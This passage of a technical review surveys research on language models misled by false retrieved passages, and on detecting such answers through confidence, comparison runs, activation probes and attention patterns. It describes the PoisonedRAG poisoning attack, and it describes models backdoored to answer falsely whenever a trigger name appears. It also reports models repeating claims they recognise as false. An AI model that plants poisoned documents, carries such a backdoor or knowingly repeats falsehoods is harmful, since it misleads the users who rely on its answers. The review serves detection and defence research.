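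| Model | False sentence alone: least → most popular | After its own answer: least → most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 98.7% | 95.3% → 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% → 98.7% | 94.6% → 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% → 97.3% | 96.0% → 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% → 94.0% | 64.4% → 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% → 72.0% | 84.6% → 53.8% |

When the false sentence came alone, popularity made almost no difference except for Llama 4 Maverick. Once the models had given their own answers, popular facts were clearly harder to override in four of the five models. For GPT-5.5, ranking facts by popularity third gives an AUROC of about 0.54 in the first condition and 0.69 in the second. An ordinary RAG system resembles the first condition, because it supplies the passage before the model has answered. If popularity is a fair stand-in for prior confidence, prior confidence should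 therefore help least in predicting when a model in such a system will be swayed.

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence against the view that a model's confidence before reading predicts whether a passage will sway it. The paper compares semantic entropy, measured before a passage is added, with a persuasion score based on the meanings of whole answers. For Llama-2 7B, on facts that had changed over time, the correlation was 0.003. Confident answers could be overturned less often and still produce a correlation near zero, because they move further when they are overturned. But semantic entropy also had almost no effect in a regression comparing cases where the model adopted the passage's answer with cases where it kept its own. The strongest predictor was the number of times editors had changed the fact on Wikidata, a public database. Unexpectedly,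 models adopted new answers more readily for facts that had never changed.

However, this result is weak evidence about misled answers. Without a passage, Llama-2 answered only about 10% of the changing facts and 13% of the unchanging ones correctly. Many of the passages were also true, so a model that adopted a passage's answer was often correcting an error. The study shows that uncertainty does not predict persuasion among facts that small models mostly do not know, while ClashEval's trend covers a wider range of knowledge.

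### How much the model trusts the source

The clearest evidence that prior confidence predicts changed answers comes from an experiment that used advice instead of passages. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other option. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it nearly always switched if its prior confidence was low and abruptly stopped switching above a confidence threshold.

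If both confidence and stated accuracy are reliable, the model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. In practice, it switched far too readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below a confidence of | Usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information, yet the model usually followed it when its own confidence was below 0.77. At stated accuracies above 70%, the model switched almost every time, so its prior confidence predicted little about whether it would switch. Showing the model its first answer reduced its rate of switching after opposing advice from 85.0% to 39.2%, which is consistent with the effect of an earlier answer in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*.

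A false passage comes with no stated accuracy, so nobody knows the threshold in advance. If the model treats search results as highly reliable, as GPT-5.5's near-universal adoption of false passages suggests, even its most confident answers may fall below the threshold.

Confidence also gives limited protection against text designed to change an answer. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) searched for natural-sounding additions that would redirect four systems built to choose among fixed options. With up to 64 attempts per question, they overturned 45% to 67% of the correct choices to which the systems had initially given a probability of at least 0.9. The additions did not have to contain false claims. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that asking a model to state its confidence did not make it more resistant to persuasive messages.

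### Disbelief without resistance

A model may also recognise a claim as false and repeat it anyway. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine open-weight models claims about Czech and Slovak subjects to turn into sentences. Some claims were true, some contained real but incorrect names or dates, and some contained invented names. In a separate step, each model classified the claims as true, false or fictional.

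Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each sentence reproduced the supplied facts. False facts scored only 0.049 lower than true ones. Large models scored 4.94 on facts they had themselves classified as true and 4.92 on those they had classified as false. Medium-sized models were slightly more faithful to facts they had classified as false. Only small models scored clearly lower on facts they had classified as false, at 3.44 compared with 3.88 for those they had classified as true, but their classifications were barely better than chance.

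The size of the penalty for false facts depended on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, the penalty was 0.177, more than three times as high, but this judge agreed less well with human ratings. Models occasionally corrected the false facts they were given. When told that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year.

The task was to reproduce the data, so a model that faithfully stated a false fact had succeeded rather than been misled. Even the best model classified only 54% of the facts correctly, so these classifications are a rough measure of belief. Still, the large models' nearly equal scores suggest that a model can repeat a claim it doubts when the task requires using the supplied text.

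## Comparing the model with and without the passage

A system can run the model with and without the passage and compare the two answers, instead of predicting whether the passage will change the answer. A misled model answers correctly without the passage, so the two answers must differ. Apart from lucky guesses and random variation between samples, comparing them can therefore catch every misled answer, whereas a confidence score from a single run cannot guarantee this.

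Comparing the model's answers with and without the passage can show the passage's effect even when the model is nearly certain both times. Suppose o4-mini is asked whom Biden picked to lead the US health department. Without the passage, it gives Xavier Becerra a probability of 0.99 and the false answer, Julian Castro, 0.01. With the passage, these probabilities are swapped. The entropy is 0.06 in both runs, so neither its level nor its change shows that the passage misled the model. The persuasion score of Du and colleagues, which compares the probability of each answer before and after the passage, is 4.50 nats.

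Asking for both answers in one prompt does not seem to be enough. Lai and Huang selected 31 questions on which the false passage had misled o4-mini, although the model had kept the right answer under a different instruction. They asked again, telling the model to state what it knew, check whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It still gave the false answer in 27 cases. It did not mention its earlier answer or point out a conflict, and in some of the longer responses it argued for the false claim. Because the model had already failed these questions, 27 out of 31 is a poor estimate of how often this happens in general. Still, the result suggests that a passage can affect what a model writes when asked to recall what it knows, which is a reason to leave the passage out of the second run.

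### Repeating a candidate answer

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty by how readily it follows its prompt. They want to separate a lack of knowledge from the variety that comes from a question having several good answers. A model asked to name a French city should vary its answers even if it knows dozens of cities, but that variety would raise ordinary entropy and make the model look unsure. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues found that existing uncertainty measures do perform worse on ambiguous questions.

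Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the method and adapt it to computer programs. It works like this:

1. Sample several answers to a question and record their probabilities.
2. Add one of the answers to the prompt, ask again, and record how probable each answer is now. Do this for every sampled answer.
3. Group the answers that have the same meaning and add up their probabilities.
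4. Compute the mutual information, which measures how much the new answer depends on the one in the prompt.

The formula is

I = Σ p(i) p(t | i) ln [p(t | i) / p̄(t)]

where p(i) is the original probability of group i, p(t | i) is the probability of group t when the prompt contains an answer from group i, and p̄(t) is the average of p(t | i) over all the groups, weighted by p(i). The table applies it to three invented models that choose between answers A and B.

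| What the model knows | P(A) at first | P(A) after the prompt repeats A | P(A) after the prompt repeats B | Entropy at first | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both are right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The last two rows have the same entropy, but mutual information is above zero only for the model that lacks knowledge. The formula for mutual information is the same as Du and colleagues' formula for susceptibility, except that it uses the model's own candidate answers instead of passages.

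Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, explain why leaning on a supplied answer can reveal ignorance. They train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, and let it see the first while it predicts the second. A model that already knows how likely each answer is gains nothing from looking. Their measure for an answer y is

V = p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)]

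Suppose a model gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. If the coin is known to be fair, seeing one toss land heads does not change the estimate, and V is 0. If the coin is known to land on one side 90% of the time, but not which side, seeing heads should raise the estimate to 0.82, and V is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. This equals the square of the model's error, since the true probability is 0.4 away from its original estimate in either direction. Johnson and colleagues prove that V equals the expected squared error for any model that is well calibrated on such pairs of outcomes.

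The proof requires both answers to come independently from the same real process, and a planted false passage breaks that condition. Ordinary language models also lack this training, and instructions to use search results can make them follow a passage even on facts they know well. When that happens, a changed answer reflects how the model treats supplied text more than gaps in its knowledge.

Tests on ordinary models give the idea moderate support at best. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues chose points in a text where a small model was unsure of the next token. They put each of its likely candidates into the prompt, followed by a second copy of the text, and measured how uncertain the model remained. They expected low remaining uncertainty to indicate that the model lacked knowledge and was copying the candidate.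 To check this, they tested whether low remaining uncertainty predicted that a larger model would be confident about the same token.

For LLaMA 7B, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's original entropy. For LLaMA 30B it was 0.61, and for three smaller models from the Pythia family it was close to chance, at 0.53 to 0.54. Removing the marker that separated the two copies of the text lowered the AUROC for LLaMA 7B from 0.68 to 0.56.

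Sharma and David compared mutual information with semantic entropy on programming problems. They sampled five programs per problem and grouped those that behaved the same way. On the easy problems, semantic entropy had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests that GPT-3.5's top program passed, while mutual information had a correlation of only −0.22. Sharma and David suggest that programming problems are rarely ambiguous, so separating ambiguity from ignorance gains little. A calculation error may also have contributed to mutual information's weaker correlation. One worked example gives a mutual information of 2.18 for three groups of programs, but the maximum for three groups is ln 3, or about 1.10.

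The main weakness of mutual information for detecting misled answers is that the model itself generates the candidate answers. If every answer sampled without the passage is "Becerra", there is only one group and the mutual information is 0, even if a passage naming Castro would change the answer. It is also 0 if the passage is in the prompt and every sample is "Castro". Mutual information can identify questions on which the model's memory is weak, but a false passage misleads a model on questions it could answer without the passage.

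### Choosing between two answers

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) study what a system should do once it has both answers. They want models to have "situated faithfulness", which means answering correctly whether the passage is true or false. They tested every question once with a true passage and once with a false one, and averaged the two accuracies. Five of their six question sets already existed. For the sixth, RedditQA, they collected Reddit posts in which people made real factual mistakes.

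With an ordinary prompt, the models usually followed the passage. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the RedditQA questions correctly with no passage, but 12.5% with a false one.

Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. In rule-based confidence reasoning, the model answers once from memory and once from the passage, in separate prompts, and a fixed rule picks one of the answers. The best rule chose the answer from memory if its probability was above a threshold, such as 0.5, and the passage's answer otherwise. Other rules had the model judge whether its own answer or the passage was correct, or compared the two answers' probabilities, as ClashEval does.

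In self-guided confidence reasoning, the model itself chooses between its answers with and without the passage. In the explicit version, the model gives the two answers in response to separate prompts, then writes how much it trusts each one before choosing. The implicit version uses a single prompt that puts the question before the passage and warns that the passage may be wrong.

The table shows the average score over the six question sets. A false passage cannot help a model answer a question it would otherwise get wrong, so Huang and colleagues put the highest possible score halfway between 100% and the model's accuracy without a passage.

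| Model | Ordinary prompt | Best fixed rule | Best self-guided version | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9% | 74.3% | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.7% | 66.9% | 69.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0% | 58.7% | 55.7% | 73.7% |

The gains over an ordinary prompt are large, at 24.2 points for GPT-4o and 17.8 for GPT-4o mini. But the GPT-4o mini results weaken the case for running the model a second time. The single prompt with a warning scored 68.9%, almost as much as the 69.5% from the version that compares two separate answers. A suitable instruction can apparently produce much of the gain for some models, although this is hard to reconcile with o4-mini's 27 failures in 31 cases. The wording of the prompts or the persuasiveness of the passages may explain the difference.

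Confidence in the answer from memory was a better basis for choosing than confidence in the passage's answer. Choosing by confidence in the passage's answer instead lowered the score from 74.3% to 62.1% for GPT-4o, from 66.9% to 53.2% for GPT-4o mini and from 58.7% to 50.0% for Llama-3-8B. This fits the evidence that models are often as confident in an answer from a false passage as in one from a true passage.

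Llama-3-8B did worse when it made the choice itself. One question asked which city had Richard Daley as mayor for 21 years. The model answered Chicago from memory, but a false passage gave the answer as Philadelphia. In its reasoning, the model correctly wrote that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976 and that it had no information about him as mayor of any other city, but still chose Philadelphia.

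Huang and colleagues improved this with training. They told the model which of the two sources was right and had it write reasoning for that choice, then told it the other source was right and had it write reasoning for that one. Training the model to prefer the reasoning for the correct choice raised the explicit version's score from 53.5% to 62.4%, and by an average of 5.9 points on two question sets left out of training. In a simpler version of the training, removing the written reasoning lowered scores by an average of 7.5 points, in line with the results of *NOVA*.

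### Judging the answer in a fresh prompt

Another option is to keep the answer the model gave with the passage and ask the same model to judge it in a new prompt that contains only the question and the answer. The model then cannot interpret a question about whether the answer is true as a question about whether the passage supports it. This method also scores the exact answer the system is about to give, so the system doesn't have to decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

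In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) used this method to study deception rather than false passages. They gave models scenarios with incentives to mislead and had GPT-5-Nano read the models' reasoning and answers to flag deception. They then showed the models their own answers, without the instructions that had produced them, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

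When no instruction had asked for a false answer, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash rated flagged answers 0.16 to 0.56 on average and unflagged answers 0.77 to 0.81. In a set of two-option ethical dilemmas where the instructions did ask for a false answer, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B rated those answers at about 0.05, the bottom of the scale. The low ratings therefore did not depend on the prompt containing the original instructions.

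A misled model might give its answer a similarly low rating, because it can answer the question correctly from memory. Asad and colleagues did not test this, and the effect may be weaker because the fresh prompt still contains the false answer. Liu and Chu found that even a single false statement can change a model's response, and the answer "Julian Castro" is in effect a very short false passage for the model judging it.

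Training can also remove the signal. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers 0.84 and 0.87 on average. The models rated each answer as they gave it, with the trigger still in the prompt, so they might have rated the same answers lower in a fresh prompt without the trigger.

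### Comparisons that assume the passage is true

Some methods run the model twice but interpret the difference in a way that would favour a misled answer. CRUX, from Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, samples ten answers with the passage and ten without it, then calculates

ΔH = H(without passage) − H(with passage)

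where H is semantic entropy. It treats a large fall in entropy as a sign that the passage has informed the answer. A second measure captures how similar all 20 answers are, and a small neural network combines the two into a confidence score. Across five question sets, this score had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 for Llama-3-8B and 0.75 to 0.91 for Qwen-14B. Yuan and colleagues kept only questions that the passage could answer, so these results say little about false passages.

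ΔH can be the same whether a passage is true or false. For the question about the caucus that Greene and Gosar tried to form, the ten answers without a passage had a semantic entropy of 0.80. If a false passage made all ten answers "Freedom First Caucus", ΔH would be 0.80, the same as if a true passage had made them all "America First Caucus". If the model were certain both with and without the passage, as in the example of Becerra and Castro, ΔH would be 0. The second measure could still detect that ten answers named one person and ten the other. Even with true passages, adding this measure raised Llama-3-8B's AUROC on a set of educational questions from 0.76 to 0.96.

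Soudani and colleagues derived a correction from their five conditions for retrieved documents. It multiplies the uncertainty of the answer given with the document by

k₄ − (k₁E + k₂R₁ + k₃R₂)

E measures whether the answers with and without the document agree, R₁ whether the document supports the answer given without it, and R₂ whether the document supports the answer given with it. All three range from 0 to 1. Soudani and colleagues chose the coefficients by testing many combinations on separate validation questions. For two of the three support measures they tried, the best values were k₁ = 0.05, k₂ = 0.05, k₃ = 0.90 and k₄ = 1.20.

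The correction helps in ordinary retrieval. With Llama2-chat, and with the MiniCheck model used to measure support, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

The correction fails when the document is false. The table gives the multiplier for five cases, taking E, R₁ and R₂ as exactly 0 or 1.

| Case | E | R₁ | R₂ | Multiplier |
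|---|---|---|---|---|
| True document, model keeps its right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| True document corrects the model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| True document, model switches to a wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.15 |
| False document misleads the model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| False document, model keeps its right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |

The formula cuts the uncertainty of a misled answer by 70% and raises the uncertainty of a right answer given despite the false document by 15%. If both started with an uncertainty of 3.0, the misled answer would end at 0.90 and the right one at 3.45. The misled answer would need to start with nearly four times the uncertainty of the right one to rank as less reliable. Soudani and colleagues do not report these cases. They follow from applying the formula to false documents, even though it assumes that documents are trustworthy.

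The coefficients also show that this correction makes little use of the comparison, since nearly all the weight is on R₂, which depends only on the document and the answer given with it. A version meant to catch misled answers would have to raise the uncertainty when the answers with and without the document disagree. But the rows for a correcting and a misleading document are identical, so this version would also raise the uncertainty of answers that the document had corrected.

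### Extra runs and empty memory

The simplest comparison needs one additional run, with a prompt that is short because it contains no passages. The other methods require more computation. The explicit version of self-guided reasoning needs three prompts, CRUX needs 20 sampled answers, and mutual information needs a further prompt for each candidate answer. When answers are free text, the system also has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

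A harder limit is that the run without the passage is only as useful as the model's memory is accurate. Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o mini show how much this matters. The table compares an ordinary prompt with their best rule, which keeps the answer from memory if the model gave that answer a high enough probability.

| | TriviaQA | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a passage | 81.7% | 20.0% |
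| With a true passage: ordinary prompt → rule | 96.0% → 89.6% | 85.3% → 64.6% |
| With a false passage: ordinary prompt → rule | 12.3% → 77.0% | 12.0% → 20.6% |

On TriviaQA, the rule raises accuracy by 64.7 points when the passage is false and lowers it by 6.4 when the passage is true, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 9% of passages are false. On ClashEval, where the model's memory is poor, it gains 8.6 points and loses 20.7, so more than about 71% of passages would have to be false for it to help. The rule does worst on questions that a model cannot answer from memory, and people often use search for such questions.

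When the model's memory is wrong, the comparison can mislead whether or not the two runs agree. If a false passage repeats an error the model already makes, the runs agree and the answer looks well supported. If the passage contains a different error, the runs disagree, but reverting to the answer from memory does not help because that answer is also wrong. GPT-4o, for example, got the olanzapine dose wrong even without a document.

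## Whether activations hold a warning that the output loses

Comparing a model's answers with and without a passage takes a second run. If the model's activations show a conflict between the passage and its memory, a system could detect it in the same run that produces the answer. There is good reason to expect such a signal, because the last step reduces thousands of numbers to a choice of next token, and most of the information in those numbers never reaches the output. The model could give a false answer from the passage a much higher probability than any other, even though the right answer, recalled from memory, was still present in the activations a few layers earlier.

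### A conflict signal in the middle layers

A transformer keeps one vector for each token and passes it through a series of layers (32 in Llama3-8B). Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling steps,

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

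where hₗ is the vector after layer l, and aₗ and mₗ are what the two blocks add. This running sum is the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, information from an early layer can stay readable later, unless something cancels it or drowns it out.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, tested whether a conflict between a passage and the model's memory can be detected in the residual stream. They used the datasets NQSwap, Macnoise and ConflictQA, which pair each question with one passage that supports the model's answer from memory and one that contradicts it. They gave Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B the question with each passage and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer.

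They then trained a linear probe for each layer to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Training raised the probability of the correct labels and penalised large weights, which made it harder for the probe to memorise its examples. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

In Llama3-8B, probes on the earliest layers did no better than chance. Accuracy rose from about layer 8, peaked at around 90% in layers 13 and 14, and then declined slightly. Llama2-7B followed the same trend on all three datasets. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio, 2026) repeated the Llama3-8B experiment on NQSwap and reached about 80% at layer 13.

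Zhao and colleagues also trained probes to predict which source the model would use when the passage contradicted its memory. These probes kept improving through the layers until layer 16 or 17, a few layers after the conflict signal peaked. The researchers conclude that the model decides between the sources after it detects the conflict. The order of the peaks fits that account but doesn't show that one step causes the other. Both signals appear before the model starts writing its answer.

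The conflict label has a weakness because NQSwap makes its contradicting passages by replacing the answer with another name, which can leave a passage slightly odd regardless of what the model has memorized. A probe that detected this oddness would score well without measuring conflict with memory. One way to check would be to test the probe on questions the model cannot answer from memory, where the edited passage does not conflict with memory.

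### Steering the choice

In a companion paper, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, edited the activations to see whether the answers would change. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. The method works like this:

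1. Collect activations from prompts with a contradicting passage, and separate the cases where the model answered from the passage from those where it answered from memory.
2. Convert the activations to features, and keep the few that best indicate which source the model used.
3. On a new prompt, reduce the features that go with the unwanted source and raise those that go with the wanted one to their usual level.

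Suppose a feature associated with using the passage has a value of 1.5, and its average when the model uses the passage is 2.0. A feature associated with memory has a value of 0.3 and an average of 1.0. At normal strength, steering towards memory lowers the passage feature by 1.5, to zero, and raises the memory feature by 0.7, to its average.

On NQSwap, steering Llama3-8B towards its memory raised the share of answers that matched its memory from 26.6% to 47.5%. Steering it towards the passage raised the share that matched the passage from 42.7% to 77.7%. Single-layer edits worked best in the middle of the network, where the conflict between memory and passage is also easiest to detect.

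This is the best evidence for the view that activations hold information that the output loses. On at least a fifth of the questions, steering recovered an answer from memory that the model would not otherwise have given with the contradicting passage in the prompt. However, more than half of the answers still did not match memory after steering, and worked examples in which the answer ignored the passage did almost as well as steering, at 43.7%.

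Steering the model towards the passage also made conflicts easier for the probe to detect, and steering it towards memory made them harder to detect. If the same is true without steering, the conflict signal would be clearest when the model is about to follow the passage, which is when a warning matters most. But the probe would then be partly measuring the model's choice of source, as well as whether the passage and memory disagree.

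### Probes for wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues instead trained probes to predict whether the answer was right. The probes are logistic regressions on the activations of selected tokens, trained on 70% of the labelled answers and tested on the rest. One version uses only the answer's final token. Another averages over several tokens, such as those with the highest or lowest uncertainty scores. The table compares the probes' AUROCs with those of two measures taken from the output.

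| Model and dataset | Average log-probability | P(True) | Probe, final token | Probe, averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9b, TruthfulQA | 0.597 | 0.530 | 0.706 | 0.734 |
| Fanar1-9b, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.672 | 0.739 | 0.765 |
| Fanar1-9b, mathematics | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.790 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.794 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.736 | 0.812 | 0.786 |
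| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 0.545 | 0.598 | 0.728 | 0.733 |
| Gemma3-12B, TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.631 | 0.810 | 0.818 |
| Gemma3-12B, mathematics | 0.683 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.786 |

How much the probes help depends on the dataset. Averaged over the three models, the averaged-token probe beats log-probability by 0.74 to 0.58 on TruthfulQA and by 0.77 to 0.69 on mathematics. On TriviaQA the two are nearly tied, at 0.790 and 0.785, and log-probability is slightly ahead for Fanar1-9b. Both probes average 0.768 across the nine combinations of model and dataset, so choosing tokens by their uncertainty brings no overall benefit. This is true even though each figure for the averaged-token probe is the best result from several ways of choosing tokens, which gives it an advantage.

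The gain on TruthfulQA is the most encouraging result for the problem of false passages. On questions about common misconceptions, a model may confidently repeat a falsehood that was frequent in its training data. A model misled by a false passage makes a similar error, except that the falsehood comes from the prompt.

However, Zhou and colleagues report no test of the probes on answers given after a false passage, even in the appendix, although their abstract says the probes capture the shifts caused by added text. The table therefore doesn't directly show whether a probe can detect misled answers.

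The closest available evidence is discouraging. Laraspata and colleagues trained a small network to detect wrong answers to TriviaQA questions from the output logits of Falcon-7B, an older model. The network's AUROC was 0.655 on that task, but fell to 0.517 when they used it on NQSwap to tell prompts with a contradicting passage from prompts with a supporting one. Networks trained on Falcon's activations also stayed near chance on NQSwap, with occasional peaks of about 0.55.

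The reverse test also failed. Probes trained to detect conflicts in Llama3-8B had AUROCs close to 0.5 when used to detect wrong answers in three other datasets. This test is less informative, because Llama3-8B was given answers written by other models. It may not have learned the right answers, and then there was no conflict for the probe to find. The Falcon test is also flawed, because its labels recorded whether the passage contradicted the model's memory, not whether the model then answered wrongly. Still, the two kinds of probe clearly measure different things, so good results on ordinary errors don't predict how well a probe would handle a false passage.

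### Attention that collapses onto planted documents

In *When Context Bites* (August 2026), Ren, Luo and colleagues both trained and tested a detector on prompts with false passages. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, along with five retrieved documents. In the poisoned condition, they replaced two of the documents with ones from PoisonedRAG, an attack that writes text to make a system give a chosen wrong answer. The model answered each question ten times.

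The answers to poisoned prompts had a higher average token probability than the answers to clean ones, and that probability varied less. The ten answers to a question were also more alike when the prompt was poisoned. An alarm based on low confidence would therefore tend to flag answers to clean prompts more often than answers to poisoned ones.

Ren and colleagues looked instead at the model's attention weights. For each document, they added up the attention from the answer's tokens to the document's tokens and divided by the document's length. They rescaled the results to sum to one and computed the entropy of these shares. If five documents have equal shares, the entropy is 1.61. If two planted documents have 40% each and the other three divide the rest equally, it is 1.27. In the experiment, entropy was markedly lower for poisoned prompts, a drop they call attention collapse.

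Their detector, D-SCAN, is a linear classifier that uses this entropy and related measures for whole documents and single tokens. The table gives its AUROC for telling poisoned prompts from clean ones. It also includes the earlier activation-based detector RevPRAG and two Qwen models that the researchers used as detectors without training them for the task.

| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
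|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.906 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.850 |
| RevPRAG | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.570 | 0.535 | 0.555 |

These detection rates are good, but they may not require activations. With one answer per question, D-SCAN scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than Qwen2.5-7B, which has no access to the answering model's attention. But the larger Qwen3-30B did little better than chance, so an untrained model is not a dependable alternative.

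Ren and colleagues used each dataset's standard split into training and test questions, with the same attack in both. They report no test on a dataset or an attack that was missing from the training data, so the detector may have learned features of PoisonedRAG's text that another attacker's text would lack.

D-SCAN's label is whether the prompt contains planted documents, not whether they misled the model, and it still worked well when the attack failed to change the answer. It is therefore useful for screening documents, but it would flag many right answers that the model gave despite the planted text.

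Attention could also concentrate for harmless reasons. Questions that combine several facts require a model to use several documents, but for a simpler question, such as whom Biden picked to lead the health department, one true document may be enough, and attention might concentrate on it. Document length could also matter. If every document received the same total attention and the two planted documents were a quarter as long as the others, dividing by length would lower the entropy from 1.61 to 1.39.

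### Forecasters given one misleading article

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events from a set of articles. They added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, to the prompts for 489 questions. The model adopted the article's evidence and openly cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%. On 2.5% (12 questions), the article swayed the model without appearing in its written reasoning. A reader of the reasoning could therefore usually tell that the article had influenced the forecast, but not that the article was false.

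Real articles had a less visible influence on the written reasoning. When the researchers removed one article at a time, they found 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt.

Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a forecast would prove right, then measured how far its estimate moved when they added or removed an article. The size of this movement had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the model's stated probability, and the probe's estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 83.6% of cases. These figures combine 489 added articles with 1,303 removals, and the researchers report no separate result for the additions. The estimate and the stated probability also moved in the same direction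 in 78.5% of the 107 silent removals, but the researchers give no such figure for the 12 questions on which a misleading article had a silent effect.

Such agreement helps show that written reasoning has left something out, but it makes the probe unsuitable for warning about false text. If a misleading article raises the model's stated probability for a wrong forecast, a probe that follows that probability will rise too. To give a useful warning, the probe's reading would have to fall as the stated probability rose. The method also compares two runs, so it doesn't provide the single-run signal that makes activations attractive. And because the model has to predict the events in the questions, it has no right answer in memory for the false article to override.

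On ordinary forecasts, a similar probe was better calibrated than the stated probability, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093, but both had an AUROC of about 0.76. Probes that read only the prompt, before the model began reasoning, did equally well. They may have been detecting how easily the question could be answered from the supplied articles, since the model was right at least 86% of the time when an article mentioned the answer and at most 33% when none did.

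### When reliance on the passage counts as a virtue

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from theory. They imagine the same model with a perfect prompt, and show that the actual model's next-token distribution cannot differ from the ideal one by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between their final activations:

KL(P* ‖ P) ≤ 2‖W‖ · ‖h* − h‖

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same form as the persuasion score of Du and colleagues. P* and h* belong to the ideal model, P and h belong to the actual one, and W is the matrix that turns activations into logits. Nobody can observe h*, so the researchers assume that three features account for most of the gap: how much the model relies on the passage, how well it understands it, and how honest it is.

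To find the first feature, they run the model on the same question and answer with two different instructions, "look at the context" and "use your own knowledge". They subtract one set of activations from the other and find the main direction of the differences over many questions. The other two features come from similar pairs of prompts. At test time, the method measures the answer's activations along the three directions and combines the measurements using three weights fitted on 256 labelled answers.

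On Llama-3.1-8B, the method detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 on questions about scientific papers, 0.78 on HotpotQA and 0.74 on questions about stories. Perplexity, which uses only token probabilities, scored 0.69, 0.70 and 0.73. The method also generalized better than a classifier trained directly on activations when both were trained on one dataset and tested on another.

These tests used genuine passages, where relying on the text is usually right. A misled answer would probably score well on all three features, because the model has relied on the passage, understood it and reported it honestly. The method would then give the answer low uncertainty, as Soudani and colleagues' correction does. The reliance direction alone might still be useful for measuring how much an answer depends on the passage. If the labelled answers included many misled ones, the weights could be fitted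 so that reliance raises the estimated uncertainty, but Bakman and colleagues did not train on such data.

### Truth directions that move with the context

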